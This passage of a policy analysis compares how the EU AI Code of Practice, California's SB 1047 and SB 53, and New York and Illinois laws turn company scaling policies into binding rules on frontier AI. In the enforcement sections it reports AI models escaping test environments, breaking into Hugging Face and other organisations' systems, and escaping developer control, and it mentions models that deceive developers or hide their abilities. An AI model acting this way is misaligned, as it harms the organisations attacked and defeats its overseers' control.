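A company that has signed the Code and is training a model more capable than any it has sold needs a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a scaling policy. In it, the company sets out when it will run quick tests during training, which tiers of risk it recognises, what safeguards each tier requires, and who is responsible for what. For each risk with tiers, the company also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days.

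The company chooses the trigger points for the quick tests, which might be dates, stages of development or amounts of computing power. Worrying results lead to a deeper assessment. A full assessment is compulsory before release in any case, and it begins with identifying the risks. The Code specifies four that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
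- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also use a structured process to search for other systemic risks, drawing on a list that ranges from major accidents to the concentration of power. It then writes scenarios describing how each risk could happen.

Next, the company tests the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most tests. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. If the company found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty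 when it judges the risk. The company uses all this information to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

The company compares the result with its own risk tiers. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable tiers, based on capability, for each of the four specified risks, and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier at a model that speeds up a trained biologist's work and a higher one at a model that lets a novice succeed. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method ensures that the risks it accepts are in fact acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or attackers get around the safeguards.

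Under Measure 4.2, the company may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, then before proceeding it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen its safeguards and repeat the assessment.

If the company proceeds, it must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. The report gives detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also explains who or what influenced the decision. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The company normally updates the report at least every six months for its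 most capable models.

After release, the company monitors the model and gives independent researchers free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must report a serious incident within a set number of days after learning that its model was involved: two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

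### What came from the companies

This chapter is structured like a scaling policy. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act's rules, which the chapter makes concrete. They were well placed to know, since Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair in the drafting, commented on their work. The companies had less influence on the general duties in Article 55, because few had published a policy by the time the Act came into force. Their influence is mainly in the Code, whose drafters took "international approaches" into account when they chose the four risks. Measure 4.2 also closely resembles the Seoul promise to continue only if the remaining risk stays below a threshold.

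| Subject | In company policies by July 2025 | In the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Most policies had them, for risks that each company chose | Measurable tiers for four specified risks |
| Tests during training | Anthropic's first policy required them after every fourfold increase in effective compute | At points the company chooses |
| Stopping | Several companies promised to halt development | No signatory proceeds unless it finds the risk acceptable |
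| Outside scrutiny | Mostly intentions to explore it | Outside testing, with some exceptions, and reports to a regulator |
| Security | Anthropic's ASL-3 aimed to stop criminals and make theft expensive for states | Protection against at least insiders and skilled non-state hackers |

The Code goes further than the companies' policies mainly on oversight. It requires a process for discovering new kinds of risk, which SaferAI's researchers found in no company's policy, and the arrangement it suggests for managing risk includes an audit function or an equivalent. Signatories must check at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. They must also log any changes to their frameworks and explain why they made them.

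On other points the Code requires less than the strictest company policy did. It sets no minimum frequency for tests during training. It describes non-state attackers as a team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, whereas ASL-3 also addressed theft by states. A signatory must consider any other attackers it expects, and may judge that these include states. The Code also requires only one tier above the model's present level. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy at the time had specified safeguards for two levels ahead, although it never clearly defined the higher set.

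The Code soon influenced scaling policies in turn. In August 2025 METR (2025), which had designed such policies in 2023, published an example of a framework that would comply with the Code. Under it, a company goes ahead with development, release or use only if it considers the risk acceptable. A November version from METR (2025) used colours to mark passages from the Code or the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that as a minimum standard the chapter might shape expectations well beyond Europe.

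### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the Commission announced about 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Anthropic signed too. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories by September 2026. Many of them are smaller firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the safety chapter covers.

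xAI signed only that chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

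Mistral's signature matters because the company never published the framework it had promised at Seoul. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must now give one to the AI Office. It may not have to publish even a summary, since signatories must do so only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European law may therefore have produced frameworks that are unavailable to outside reviewers, who grade companies on what they publish.

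A company that doesn't sign the Code is still bound by the Act. It must assess and mitigate systemic risk and persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance, though not a legally binding one. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But they could still face enforcement, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

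### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them immediately. It had to wait one year for new models and two for those already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the first year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office to meet the standards.

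That period ended on schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

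Days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also had an urgent case, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If so, the reporting system had not given regulators the early warning it was meant to provide, although OpenAI may still have been within the five days that the Code allows companies to report a serious breach.

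The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

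In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on Euronews reporting. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that these could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

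The case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disputed its reach. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Soares recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that Google has since disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. If the exemption covers all such tests, the Commission has little power over a model until the company sells it.

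### The dispute over Measure 4.2

Hubinger's plan in 2023 relied on governments turning company policies into "hard regulation". In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Karnofsky, who had led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote that no such regulation had arrived. In his account, the most promising laws largely required companies to have something like a scaling policy, and none had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. A critic objected that Measure 4.2 of the Code is exactly such a requirement. It allows companies to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, which they determine using the method of scaling policies, and every major developer had agreed to comply.

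The critic was wrong to say "every major developer", since Meta had refused to sign. The rest of the objection has some merit. Measure 4.2 covers development as well as release. It has no escape clause, so a signatory cannot justify continuing by pointing to a reckless competitor. The company must also defend its decision in writing to a regulator that can run its own tests on the model. Anthropic signed the Code before it dropped its own pause commitment, and that policy change did not cancel its signature. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations.

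But the company still decides what counts as acceptable. Two signatories with equally dangerous models could set different criteria, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed Measure 4.2. A company could still try to take competitors into account by basing its criteria on how much risk its model adds to the risk from models rivals already sell. It would then have to explain how that keeps the overall risk acceptable, which would be difficult if the rivals' models were dangerous.

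The Code partly limits this freedom. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a criterion that no model could fail would be hard to defend. Frameworks must also be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. This should stop a company from using an industry-wide decline in standards to justify its own. In practice, these limits depend on the AI Office telling a company that its criteria are too lax, and it was not publicly known to have done so by early December 2026.

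The condition is also weaker for training than for release. Measure 4.2 forbids further development when the risk is unacceptable, but most of the specific steps it lists concern the market, such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission's strongest powers also concern the market. It can take a model off the European market, but it has no express power to order a company to stop training the next one. Hubinger had imagined a government test that a developer must pass before it can continue scaling. Under the Code, the developer decides whether to continue, and the regulator can examine its reasoning.

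Karnofsky was right that Europe had not prescribed a pause at a particular level of danger, but he understated how far the Code goes. A company that follows the Code cannot lawfully treat its scaling policy as a mere statement of intent. If it releases a model that fails the company's own criteria, the Commission can use the release as evidence that the company has not mitigated systemic risk, which the Act requires it to do.

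### Marks for Europe

As of 6 December 2026, Europe rates as a strong partial success on passage into law. The Code goes beyond publication by requiring companies to link capabilities to safeguards and justify the link to a regulator. Europe falls short of a full success because the binding Act contains no such link, and the Code is voluntary and lets companies set their own criteria. The rating would rise to a full success if the AI Office rejected a developer's criteria as too weak and the decision held.

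Karnofsky's expectation that the law would go further than company policy also proved partly right. Compared with the policies in force in July 2025, the Code adds outside testing, reporting deadlines and the threat of fines, and it holds companies with weaker practices, such as xAI, to those that the leading companies had developed. But its rule on when companies must stop goes no further than what Microsoft and Anthropic had already promised.

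## California: SB 1047 vetoed, SB 53 enacted

California's legislature has passed two bills on the most capable AI models, both by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it but lets them decide most of what it says. Because the bills had the same author and went to the same governor, comparing them is a good way to see which parts of a scaling policy California was willing to turn into law.

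### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as many operations, by outside estimates. The bill also covered any model made by further training a covered model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

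SB 1047 covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Mass casualties or damage on that scale also counted if a model caused them while acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other harms of comparable severity.

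Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a scaling policy, and publish it with limited redactions. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown, and be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

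SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have barred them from using such a model internally, except for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, get an independent audit every year.

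"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so the bill did not say which safeguards were enough. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been decisive, but a company with a much weaker policy than its competitors would have been easier to sue, so good practice at some companies would have put pressure on the rest. However, if all the leading companies had lowered their standards together, the comparison would have become easier to pass.

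The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that barely met the bill's threshold, 10 per cent came to about $10 million. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

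Wiener's original bill had been tougher. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state entity to oversee the development of these models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five sets of amendments between 5 June and 22 August. The August amendments had the greatest effect. They removed the proposed oversight division and the criminal penalty for lying to it, replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, and limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. A smaller regulatory board remained, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists it, the audits and the 72-hour reports among the bill's main provisions.

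### The companies and the veto

Anthropic prompted many of the August changes. In July 2024 it told Wiener it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to let companies design their own precautions and hold them responsible for the results, instead of enforcing detailed rules before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

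Amodei used the voluntary policies as an argument for the law. He wrote that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had them, but that some developers had none, others had vague ones, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its policy or test results. Wiener made a similar argument, calling the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Christiano had predicted in 2023 that company policies would help lawmakers in this way.

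OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day as Amodei's. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and companies out of California. Its main objection was therefore that a state would be making the rules, not that its own policy made rules unnecessary. Wiener answered that the bill would only require companies to do what they had already promised.

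In June, Google and Meta had both sent letters criticizing the bill. Meta objected most strongly to making developers liable for what other people did with their models, which it thought would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against the bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill.

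The legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* gives the Senate vote as 32 to 1, but that was the May vote on an earlier version.

Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might need to act alone if Congress did nothing, and he did not argue that the companies' own policies were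 enough.

Newsom's objection to selecting models by size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and adds a test of company size. He was probably willing to accept a rough threshold for a duty to publish, but not for a duty of care with large penalties.

### From the expert report to SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, independent assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill.

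The report called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The approach is meant to address the problem that rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed, so the state should first require companies to produce evidence. The authors are not disinterested, as one of them, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

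Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that, following the experts' recommendations, the bill would also require the largest developers to publish their safety practices.

Anthropic endorsed the new bill in September. OpenAI lobbied against it (Fortune, 2026). In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This was the clearest attempt in either campaign to substitute a voluntary commitment for a state requirement. A company that signed the Code would still have had to answer to the European regulator, so OpenAI was not quite appealing to its own policy.

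Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the tech industry's lobbying weakened SB 53. The July version included annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law has none. The legislature made the last major changes to the bill on 5 September, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law Newsom eventually signed.

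### What SB 53 requires

*SB 53* has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

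A large developer must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company:

- sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applies safeguards in response to its assessments;
- reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to serious incidents;
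- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The framework must also cover recognised standards, internal governance and how the company revises it. These subjects cover most of what METR wanted in a scaling policy in 2023, except what METR called "response", the readiness to stop. The law also requires the company only to describe its approach to each subject, so it does not set any threshold or specify which safeguards must follow.

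A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, along with their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The public does not see these summaries. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about whether it has followed its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

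Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of protected employees. An engineer on another team who discovered a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

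| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety document | Must be good enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the company follows its framework and publishes its summaries |
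| Stopping | Requires the ability to halt training and a description of when the company would do so | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only from large developers. For a company that just meets the threshold for a large developer, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

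### A deleted promise and a broken one

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that, if one of its models can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will stop training more capable models until its security is strong enough to protect that one. Early tests suggest that the next model may reach this threshold in the summer, and on 1 April the company deletes the promise from its framework.

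The deletion is a material change, so the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, but it does not need anyone's permission. The statute does not require the justification to be convincing or the new framework to be as strict as the old one. The new framework must still describe how the company sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but it does not have to include a pause. The company has therefore not broken SB 53, as long as its explanation is not materially misleading.

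In June the model reaches the former threshold and the company continues training, which is also lawful because its framework no longer requires it to stop. If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its tests and their results. If it uses the model only internally, any summary goes confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. The public would know by 1 May that the company had dropped its promise to stop at this threshold, but might not learn until much later that the model had reached it.

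The statute is also unclear about which framework applies during the 30 days if the company has not yet published the new one. If the model reached the threshold on 15 April, before publication, the only public version would still contain the promise, and a court might hold the company to that version.

If the company instead leaves the promise in its framework but continues training anyway, it breaks the law by not following its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the violation. If the company also claims in its release report that it followed the framework, it commits a further violation. SB 53 does not specify whether each day of training in breach of the framework is a separate violation. A model at this scale can easily cost $100 million to train, so a single maximum penalty would be 1 per cent of the cost or less. The statute does not itself empower a court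 to order the company to stop training.

SB 53 therefore makes breaking a promise more costly than withdrawing it. This helps outsiders, who can rely on a framework while it is in force, and a company that weakens its framework must do so openly. But it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework, because firm promises are easier to break than vague ones. In February 2026, Anthropic lawfully withdrew its pause commitment and published its reasons.

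Under SB 1047, the company could also have rewritten its protocol, but it would still have had a duty to take reasonable care. A court could have considered whether a careful developer would have continued and whether competitors had kept a similar safeguard. If the model posed an unreasonable risk, the bill would have barred the company from releasing it, even if the protocol allowed it.

### Complaints and a gap in the reporting rules

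As of early December 2026, the attorney general was not publicly known to have sought a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking it twice.

Fortune (2026) reported that the first complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI had rated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework's safeguards for such models were meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work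 alone for long periods, and that this one did not.

OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but its defence exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law punishes a company for breaking its own rules, so vaguer rules are harder to enforce. A company can also clarify a disputed rule in its own favour in the report that accompanies the model, as OpenAI did. SB 1047 would have made this defence harder by requiring rules clear enough for a third party to check.

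The question came up again after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that month that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly applied the safeguards its framework required for large-scale internal use of its models. The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so for its new Astra models. This allegation is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a document, though OpenAI could still dispute what it had promised.

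Pho reported that the state considered the break-in itself to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. Most incidents the law defines involve death, injury or other actual catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape oversight can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, none of which triggered the law either.

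Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, and he has a good case. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls around it, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require a death. The state could still have argued over whether the risk had increased, but OpenAI would have had far more reason to report the break-in, and three days to do it.

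In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company now called SB 53 an "important foundation". OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own security. One expert told Fortune that the proposal might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors. The proposal would fill a gap in the law, but it would not give the state any say over how dangerous a model may become before its developer must stop.

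### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws as its basis: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. The suit does not seek penalties under SB 53.

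The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, without proper supervision. It also alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored and contained such tests. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

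*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Bonta wanted a court to prohibit the unfair practices, make OpenAI repay money people and organisations had lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

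One of the allegations in Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate SB 53 if those policies are part of its published framework. He may have relied on more general laws because they allow a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 offers only a penalty. Under those laws, he also avoids having to argue over what OpenAI's framework meant. SB 53 could still support his case, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

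Private organisations cannot seek penalties under SB 53, so they have turned to the same law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from the same month, is a suit by Public Citizen and three other non-profits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The non-profits argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent the harm their models cause. If either suit succeeds, a court could impose on a developer the kind of obligation that Newsom vetoed in 2024, without a new statute.

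### Marks for California

As of early December 2026, California is a partial success on passage into law. SB 53 took the published framework from the companies' policies and made it binding, but companies still decide how to link safeguards to capabilities. Europe did better because companies that follow the EU Code must justify that link to a regulator. SB 1047 would have come close to a full success, because it would have required safeguards strong enough to satisfy a legal duty and prohibited releases that were too dangerous.

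California also partly succeeded in making law stricter than company policy. SB 53 went beyond the company policies in force in September 2025 by requiring incident reports, protecting some whistleblowers and penalizing broken commitments. It did not require any safeguard that a leading developer had not already promised, and its requirements on stopping were weaker than what Microsoft or Anthropic had promised. If a company lowers its own standard, its obligations under SB 53 also fall.

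Karnofsky expected lawmakers to treat company practice as a minimum if political support for stricter rules was strong. SB 1047 is a fair test of that support because the legislature voted on it before anyone knew whether it would become law. The bill went beyond company practice, and three-quarters of the Senate and three-fifths of the Assembly voted for it. Karnofsky's prediction therefore held for the legislature but not for the state as a whole, because the governor vetoed the bill and its support in the Assembly was six votes short of the 54 needed to override him.

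## New York, Illinois and the US federal government

After SB 53, state laws required more proof from developers but did not require them to build safer models. New York gave developers less time to report incidents and set up an office to supervise them, and Illinois became the first state to require independent audits. Neither state requires developers to withhold a dangerous model. New York's legislature voted for such a rule, but it was removed during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, although some proposals before it had become much stricter.

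### The release ban New York dropped

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which had the same central rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a crime that the model committed on its own. Developers also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against that risk. Deployment included most internal use, so the ban would have generally applied even if a company kept a dangerous model for its own staff.

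Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had threatened to veto it or substitute California's text, and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. Hochul had a point, because the bill never explained what made a risk unreasonable. But the amendments replaced the whole article without defining unreasonable risk, and left out both the ban and the duty to have safeguards.

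Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, moving the start of New York's RAISE Act to 1 January 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird had expected the original text to take effect on 19 March, so New York may technically have had a release ban for the eight days before she signed.

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act from January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Has spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Has annual revenue over $500 million | Has annual revenue over $500 million |
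| Dangerous release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
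| Court order to stop a violation | Attorney general may seek one | Not provided for | Not provided for |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the new threshold for a large developer is identical to California's. Under this threshold, a start-up that spends heavily on training but has few customers is exempt from most of the duties, although its models may be as dangerous as any other developer's.

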